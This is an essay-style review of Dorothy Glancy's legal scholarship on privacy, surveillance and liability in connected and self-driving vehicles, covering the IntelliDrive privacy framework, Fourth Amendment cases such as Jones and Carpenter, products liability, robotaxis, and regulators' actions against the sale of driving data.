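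In its commentary, the coalition defined a reasonable expectation of privacy more broadly than courts do under the Fourth Amendment, so it could offer drivers privacy that the Supreme Court had refused them in *Knotts*. Enforcement was the weak point, because the principles mostly set out what organizations "should" do. The coalition left detailed rules for later, and in the commentary it envisaged only an internal process for complaints.

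In *Privacy in Autonomous Vehicles*, Glancy (2012) calls the limits "far more innovative and important" than the principles. They cover seven areas, including toll collection, law enforcement and private commerce. Limit 4 bars the police from using the network to record live video or voice from inside a car, or to control its driving from outside. Under the limits, people also need not supply personal information unless the law requires it, as it does for permits to carry hazardous materials. A flat ban like Limit 4 is easier to check than the principle on fair use, which requires balancing. But the coalition had no power over the police or Congress, and the ban applied only to this network, not to a carmaker's own cellular service, such as General Motors' OnStar.

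It is unknown how much of the framework was written by Glancy. In 2012 she praised the drafting as painstaking and precedent-setting, credited it to the subcommittee and did not claim to have written any of it. The rules on notice and deletion resemble her 1995 proposals, but this is weak evidence that she wrote them, because the coalition adapted the rules from well-known international guidelines. Given her work for the program, she may have helped write the text she praised.

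The promised anonymity soon proved difficult to engineer. Cars can act on a safety message only if they can trust the sender, so every message has to carry a digital certificate. Anyone could trace a car that kept using the same certificate, so the designers planned to issue bundles of anonymous ones that expired in less than a week. The ITS Joint Program Office's *Anonymity and IntelliDrive* (2009), a discussion paper for the Department of Transportation, estimated that keeping cars supplied with certificates over DSRC would take about 100,000 roadside sites, even if the cars at first communicated only with each other. The designers also put gaps in the traffic data so that nobody could reconstruct a car's route, but on streets with traffic lights the gaps removed too much information.

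The paper offered "anonymity by policy" as an alternative. Cars would carry identifying certificates that lasted much longer, perhaps a year, and operators would remove the identifying data as early as possible. One employee in the right place could then disclose private data, whereas a snoop trying to trace a car under the original design would need live data and the logs of two separate authorities. The paper argued that the framework permitted the change because its first principle called for anonymous information only "whenever possible". This is a fair reading, and it left drivers with little assurance once anonymity became expensive.

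In 2012 Glancy still recommended the framework as a model, although the department had already renamed the program twice. The national network was never built. In 2017 the department proposed requiring the radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses in 2020 and assigned the rest to a rival technology based on cellular standards. Its final rules, adopted in November 2024, gave the remaining DSRC operators about two years to switch.

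In June 2026 ITS America (2026), the association for intelligent transportation, asked for a federal privacy law that would preserve organizations' ability to collect, use and share transportation data, including for law enforcement. It wanted the same standards in all fifty states because it thought differing state laws held back life-saving technology. In 1995 Glancy had warned that uniform federal rules overriding state laws would be controversial unless they protected privacy at least as well as the strictest state did.

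## Privacy and liability in self-driving vehicles

Glancy had studied toll tags and trackers, which recorded where people drove, since the 1990s. Self-driving cars would record this too, and would also take over the driving. She spoke about these cars at a Santa Clara symposium on January 20, 2012, three days before the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*. The case became her main legal authority in *Privacy in Autonomous Vehicles*, published that December.

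California's courts recognize two kinds of privacy interest, one in making personal decisions without interference and one in controlling sensitive information. Glancy adds a third:

- Autonomy interests concern a person's control over where, when and how she travels, and over who can know, predict or decide it.
- Personal information interests concern data about an identifiable person: who collects it, why, how long they keep it and who else sees it.
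- Surveillance interests concern being watched or tracked, and combine the other two. Glancy treats them separately because of their political effect, since people who think the government is watching may stay away from a union meeting or a mosque.

The autonomy interest is very broad, and Glancy does not reconcile it with her 1979 distinction between privacy and liberty. She cites the Supreme Court's contraception and abortion rulings as examples of this interest. The Court overruled its 1973 abortion decision in 2022, so this part of her argument now has weaker legal support.

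### One trip in two kinds of car

Glancy describes two models of self-driving car. The self-contained vehicle relies on its own cameras, radar, laser sensors and stored maps, and sends no data out. Google's experimental car worked roughly this way. The interconnected vehicle constantly exchanges data with other cars and a wireless network, and someone could control it through that network. She expected real cars to combine the two.

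Suppose a woman takes a self-driving car to an abortion clinic. If the car is self-contained and belongs to her, the full record of the trip is inside it, which could include the destination she entered, the route, her arrival time and whatever the sensors picked up on the way. The police would have to get into the car to read it, which Glancy thinks would likely require probable cause and a warrant. They could also pressure or trick her into consenting, and a thief or hacker could take the data without any legal process. To follow her in real time, officers would have to tail the car or attach a tracker.

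An interconnected car reports its position throughout the trip, so the network's operator may end up with a record of the car's movements. The police can then seek that record from the operator instead of the passenger. In 2012 they could often get such records with a subpoena, without showing probable cause, and the passenger might never find out. A spouse's lawyer could seek the same record in a divorce case.

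A network operator could also change the trip, either by sending a false report that the road to the clinic was blocked, to make the car turn away, or by ordering the car to stop or go somewhere else. Glancy calls a car under complete outside control a "puppet vehicle" and says its user has no personal autonomy left.

The self-contained car protects its owner's privacy better than anyone else's. It has to distinguish toddlers from fireplugs, so its sensors take in everything around it. Glancy calls it a "mobile panopticon", after Bentham's prison. A stranger's car driving past a clinic might record a woman going in, and she could do nothing about it. As a precedent, Glancy cites federal sanctions against Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from home Wi-Fi networks. The precedent is weaker than Glancy suggests, because the Federal Communications Commission penalized Google for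 obstructing its investigation, not for collecting the data.

A self-driving car might give disabled or elderly people who cannot drive their first chance to travel alone. Glancy calls this a possible "devil's bargain", because they would also have to accept a log of every journey and perhaps outside control. A network that rationed road space could make disabled passengers travel outside rush hour. She reports that some disabled people would rather take the bus, though she gives no source. She also notes that Nevada required two people in every self-driving car, one of them licensed and able to take over, which would have ruled out traveling alone.

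### Delegating the driving

Glancy argues that letting a car make more decisions does not necessarily reduce its user's autonomy, by which she means independence in making choices. People can hand some choices to an agent while keeping others. Someone who asks a friend to pick up ingredients for dinner has not lost control of her life. Similarly, a passenger can choose the destination and departure time and leave the speed and route to the car.

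The comparison holds as long as the car serves its passenger's interests. The law requires a human agent to be loyal to the person who appointed them, but software follows the instructions of the company that wrote it, and that company may have an interest in taking the passenger past an advertiser's restaurant. Glancy discusses such advertising elsewhere in the article but does not connect it to delegation. Delegating a choice also requires understanding what one is giving up and being able to refuse. Glancy doubts that most users will understand the technology, and her disabled traveler may have no realistic way to refuse. Whether a self-driving car reduces its user's autonomy therefore depends on who else can give it instructions and on what other ways of traveling remain.

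In a footnote, Glancy writes that if self-driving cars became safer, cleaner and more reliable than any human driver, the government might ban human driving and so eliminate "by regulation a major aspect of human autonomy". She also mentions the singularity, a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and overrides human choices. In that case, she writes, self-driving vehicles "might pose serious existential risk to human beings". She cites the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but does not discuss the subject further.

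She had already excluded vehicles with emotions and independent judgment, which existed only in fiction, such as KITT in *Knight Rider* and the murderous Plymouth in *Christine*. Her argument about delegation depends on this exclusion, because a car that decided for itself where to go and why would not be carrying out anyone's choice.

### *Jones*, *Carpenter* and the records that companies hold

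In *Jones*, officers put a GPS device on a car driven by a suspected drug dealer and tracked it for a month without a valid warrant. All nine justices ruled against the government. Glancy reads the decision as suggesting that the police also need a warrant to track someone through a self-driving car's network. Several justices had compared the tracker to a device hidden in a person's overcoat during oral argument, and Glancy suggests that using a self-driving car may be rather like wearing an overcoat in terms of privacy.

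The Court's decision was narrower than that, because Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for five justices rested on the fact that officers had physically attached a device to the car. Tracking a networked car doesn't require attaching anything, since the car already transmits its location. The opinion also held only that the police had carried out a search, and did not decide whether every such search needs a warrant. The concurring opinions, in which five justices expressed concern about long-term tracking by any method, could offer Glancy more support. She was more careful in 2014, when she noted that the Court had not dealt with a GPS device already in the car with the owner's consent.

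The third-party doctrine worried Glancy more. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for their bank's records about them or for the phone numbers they dial, because they have given that information to a company. Under this doctrine, a car's design can determine its owner's constitutional protection, because a trip record has strong protection while it stays in the car but very little once a copy reaches the operator. In *Jones*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called this approach "ill suited to the digital age", but no other justice joined her opinion.

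The Court came closer to Glancy's view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his carriers, using court orders that did not require probable cause. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days or more of these records is a search and generally requires a warrant, even though a company holds them. The decision gave legal force to much of what the concurring justices had said in *Jones* and made the first large exception to the third-party doctrine.

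*Carpenter* might still not protect the woman in the interconnected car. Chief Justice John Roberts described the ruling as narrow and did not decide whether it applied to live tracking or to records covering less than a week, such as a record of an hour-long trip to a clinic. He also contrasted phones with cars, because people get out of their cars but carry their phones nearly everywhere, including into doctors' offices.

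Lower courts have had to decide how far the ruling goes. In *United States v. Diggs* (2019), a federal judge in Chicago applied it to a month of GPS records kept by a car dealer's tracking service, which is similar to the network operator in Glancy's example. Massachusetts's highest court held in 2020 that four license-plate cameras on two bridges did not record enough to count as a search, but that a denser network could. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across the city, an example of what Glancy calls mass surveillance.

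Appeals courts then disagreed about geofence warrants, which order a company to identify devices that were near a given place at a given time. Police could similarly ask a carmaker to identify every vehicle near a clinic. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the Constitution forbids geofence warrants. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit allowed the evidence in *United States v. Chatrie*, but its judges could not agree on a reason. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the case.

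Police might also search data inside the car without a warrant under the rule from *Carroll*, now called the automobile exception. Glancy thought courts had narrowed this exception so much that it would rarely matter for self-driving cars. Barrett (2017) takes it more seriously in *Herbie Fully Downloaded*. Barrett uses Glancy's two models to show how a car's design affects the third-party doctrine, then argues that courts should depart from the automobile exception and require a warrant for vehicle data. Barrett's concern is justified, because even as Glancy describes the exception, officers with probable cause can search without a warrant.

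Both draw on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant to search an arrested man's phone. In *Sharing the Road*, Glancy (2014) points out that the arrest followed a traffic stop and that the Court did not apply the automobile exception to the phone. She expected courts to treat a car full of personal data the same way.

### What Glancy wanted designers and lawmakers to do

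Glancy wanted privacy protections in place before self-driving cars went on sale. She favored privacy by design, an approach that Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's privacy commissioner, had promoted and the Federal Trade Commission had endorsed. Its first step is a privacy impact assessment, a study done before launch of how a system will affect people's privacy. Federal agencies already had to do these assessments for their own computer systems. Glancy wanted one for every self-driving car project, covering autonomy and surveillance as well as data.

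Her next remedy was to collect as little personal information as possible. A traffic planner needs to know how many cars used a road and how fast they went, but not whose they were. Removing names is not enough, because someone can often identify people again by matching the remaining data with another database. While self-driving cars are rare, even a car's make and where it was seen may identify the owner. Glancy proposed reducing the data to summaries and keeping no individual records. A car that needs personal information to pay a toll should delete it afterward. Cars should encrypt what they keep, and users should be able to take back control from outsiders.

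She also wanted legislation to require informed consent and regular privacy audits, and to ban the use of self-driving cars for surveillance. Congress passed none of the location-privacy bills she listed as pending in 2012.

Glancy does not weigh the loss of evidence that deletion can cause. If a self-driving car injures a cyclist, its log may be the best evidence of what went wrong. Erasing the log to protect the passenger's privacy would also help the manufacturer in court. A short retention period with a duty to preserve data after a crash would reduce this conflict, though it would leave some record of every recent trip.

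### Connected cars and who pays for crashes

In 2014 Glancy turned to cars that still have drivers but communicate by radio. *Sharing the Road* divides their technology into two types. Safety systems use the dedicated short-range radio from the VII program to warn of collisions, and the Department of Transportation thought they might prevent 80% of crashes involving unimpaired drivers. Mobility applications, such as navigation and entertainment, mostly use cellular networks. The two types raise nearly opposite privacy problems:

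| | Safety systems | Mobility applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver's choice | None if the government requires them; the design had no off switch | Drivers usually choose them, often without knowing what data they send |
| Personal information | Anonymous messages, with no plan to store them | Often linked to a user's account or credit card |
| Police access | Anyone nearby can receive the messages, but matching them to a car is hard | Police can often get stored data with a subpoena or a court order |
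| Use to car insurers | Little | Prices based on mileage and driving style |

A car's safety system broadcasts the car's location, speed, heading and braking ten times a second, and other cars can receive these messages about a kilometer away. Glancy doubts that federal agencies would collect the messages in bulk, partly because each car would send 51,840,000 a day. But ten a second is 864,000 a day, so her figure is sixty times too high, and storage would be a much smaller obstacle than she thought. It would still be difficult to work out which car sent which message.

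Longoria (2017), in *Invisible, but Not Transparent*, trusts the design less and expects connected cars to send highly sensitive information over a fairly insecure network. He asks whether a stranger could use an open-records law to get data that a car sends to a state-owned roadside sensor, a question that recalls Glancy's 1995 work. Longoria first distinguishes connected cars from self-driving cars, whose manufacturers cover data in user agreements. Those agreements often give the manufacturer a perpetual license to use the data, so they are a poor substitute for privacy law. He then drops the distinction when he discusses what data cars collect, because most driverless cars will have both technologies. Glancy had made a similar point about her own two models.

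According to *Sharing the Road*, a person injured when a connected car fails to give a warning and crashes can sue under products liability, the law on harm from defective goods. Potential defendants include the dealer and the makers of the car and the radio. The plaintiff might argue that one unit was badly made, that the whole design was dangerous or that the maker failed to explain the risks. A federal rule requiring the equipment would not excuse a manufacturer whose equipment was defective. Lawsuits could become very expensive when several connected cars collide, because each car's driver, insurer and manufacturers would be involved. Glancy could not say how large the risk was. She found more reported cases about the theft of navigation systems than products liability cases about them, of which there were fewer than ten.

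Safety regulators had announced in February 2014 that they would move toward requiring the radios, and Glancy thought the messages would be "indispensable" to driverless cars in some situations. The government later abandoned the requirement. Ray and Skorup write in *Smart Cities, Dumb Infrastructure* (2020) that federal regulators had largely stopped designing such systems themselves, and that companies were building ones that looked nothing like the federal plans. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, noted that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix on streets with no special equipment.

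### The 2016 digest on driverless vehicles

Glancy, Peterson and Graham (2016) wrote *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* for state highway departments and other policymakers. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program published it as a legal research digest. The three, who all taught at Santa Clara, predicted that driverless vehicles would join ordinary traffic "sometime within the next decade".

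The digest starts with how lawmakers dealt with railroads, steamboats, airplanes and the first cars, and then describes the technology. It focuses on civil liability, crime and insurance, but also covers privacy and security. Glancy and colleagues conclude that existing law will apply to driverless vehicles but that some of it will have to change, mainly the rules that assume a human driver is in control.

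The three central subjects, civil liability, insurance and criminal law, all rest on the assumption that a person is driving. After an ordinary crash, the victim usually claims against the driver, the driver's insurer pays, and a prosecutor may charge the driver with reckless or drunk driving. When the only person in the car is a passenger, a victim has more reason to sue the manufacturer, which makes the products liability rules in Glancy's 2014 article more important. Insurance based on a driver's age and record also makes less sense. The problem is hardest in criminal law, because most serious driving offenses depend on what a person did or intended, and the passenger may have done nothing.

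The three authors list many possible responses, including permits, performance standards, criminal penalties, public insurance programs and leaving matters to the market. They expect lawmakers to rely heavily on past practice. Later in the National Academies edition of the digest, they connect driverless vehicles to mileage-based road charges and say land-use lawyers do not know whether the cars will make towns more pleasant and sustainable.

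The authors share credit and do not say who wrote which part. Graham may have drafted the history, since he published an article in 2012 on how tort law absorbed earlier inventions. Glancy may have written the privacy material, which is close to her other work.

### Robotaxis and the sale of driving data

The digest's forecast came true. By the end of 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week in several American cities. As Glancy expected, its cars combine her two models. They drive with their own sensors and maps but stay in contact with the company, whose staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

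Glancy's 2012 article concentrates on personal vehicles and leaves taxis aside. A woman who takes a robotaxi to a clinic never has sole possession of the trip record, because Waymo has her account, pickup point and destination. She therefore lacks the stronger protection Glancy described for records that only the rider holds. A blind passenger can now travel alone in a robotaxi, but with the same weaker protection.

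Glancy thought manufacturers would avoid open surveillance of passengers unless the government required it, because such surveillance would destroy trust. Waymo openly puts cameras in its cabins, and people still ride. Her prediction of a "mobile panopticon" was more accurate, since in 2025 the Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car while looking for a hit-and-run driver.

The clearest abuse of driving data so far has involved ordinary connected cars. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, and selling data about their trips and driving habits without proper consent. Insurers used some of the data to raise prices or refuse coverage. The commission's final order of January 2026 bars General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires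 the company to get drivers' consent before collecting most of the data. California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025, partly for making it too hard to opt out of the sale of personal data.

These cases bear out a remark Glancy made to a reporter in 2020. She thought companies might find it harder to sell data from private vehicles and expected the issue to be "very contentious over the next couple of decades", according to Santa Clara University School of Law's *Dorothy Glancy was quoted on msn.com about the implications of cars' cameras* (2020). The article mentioned new privacy laws in Europe and California as a threat to companies that depended on such sales. California has since used its law against Honda, but the federal case against General Motors rested on a much older ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and regulators brought it only after the company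 had sold the data.
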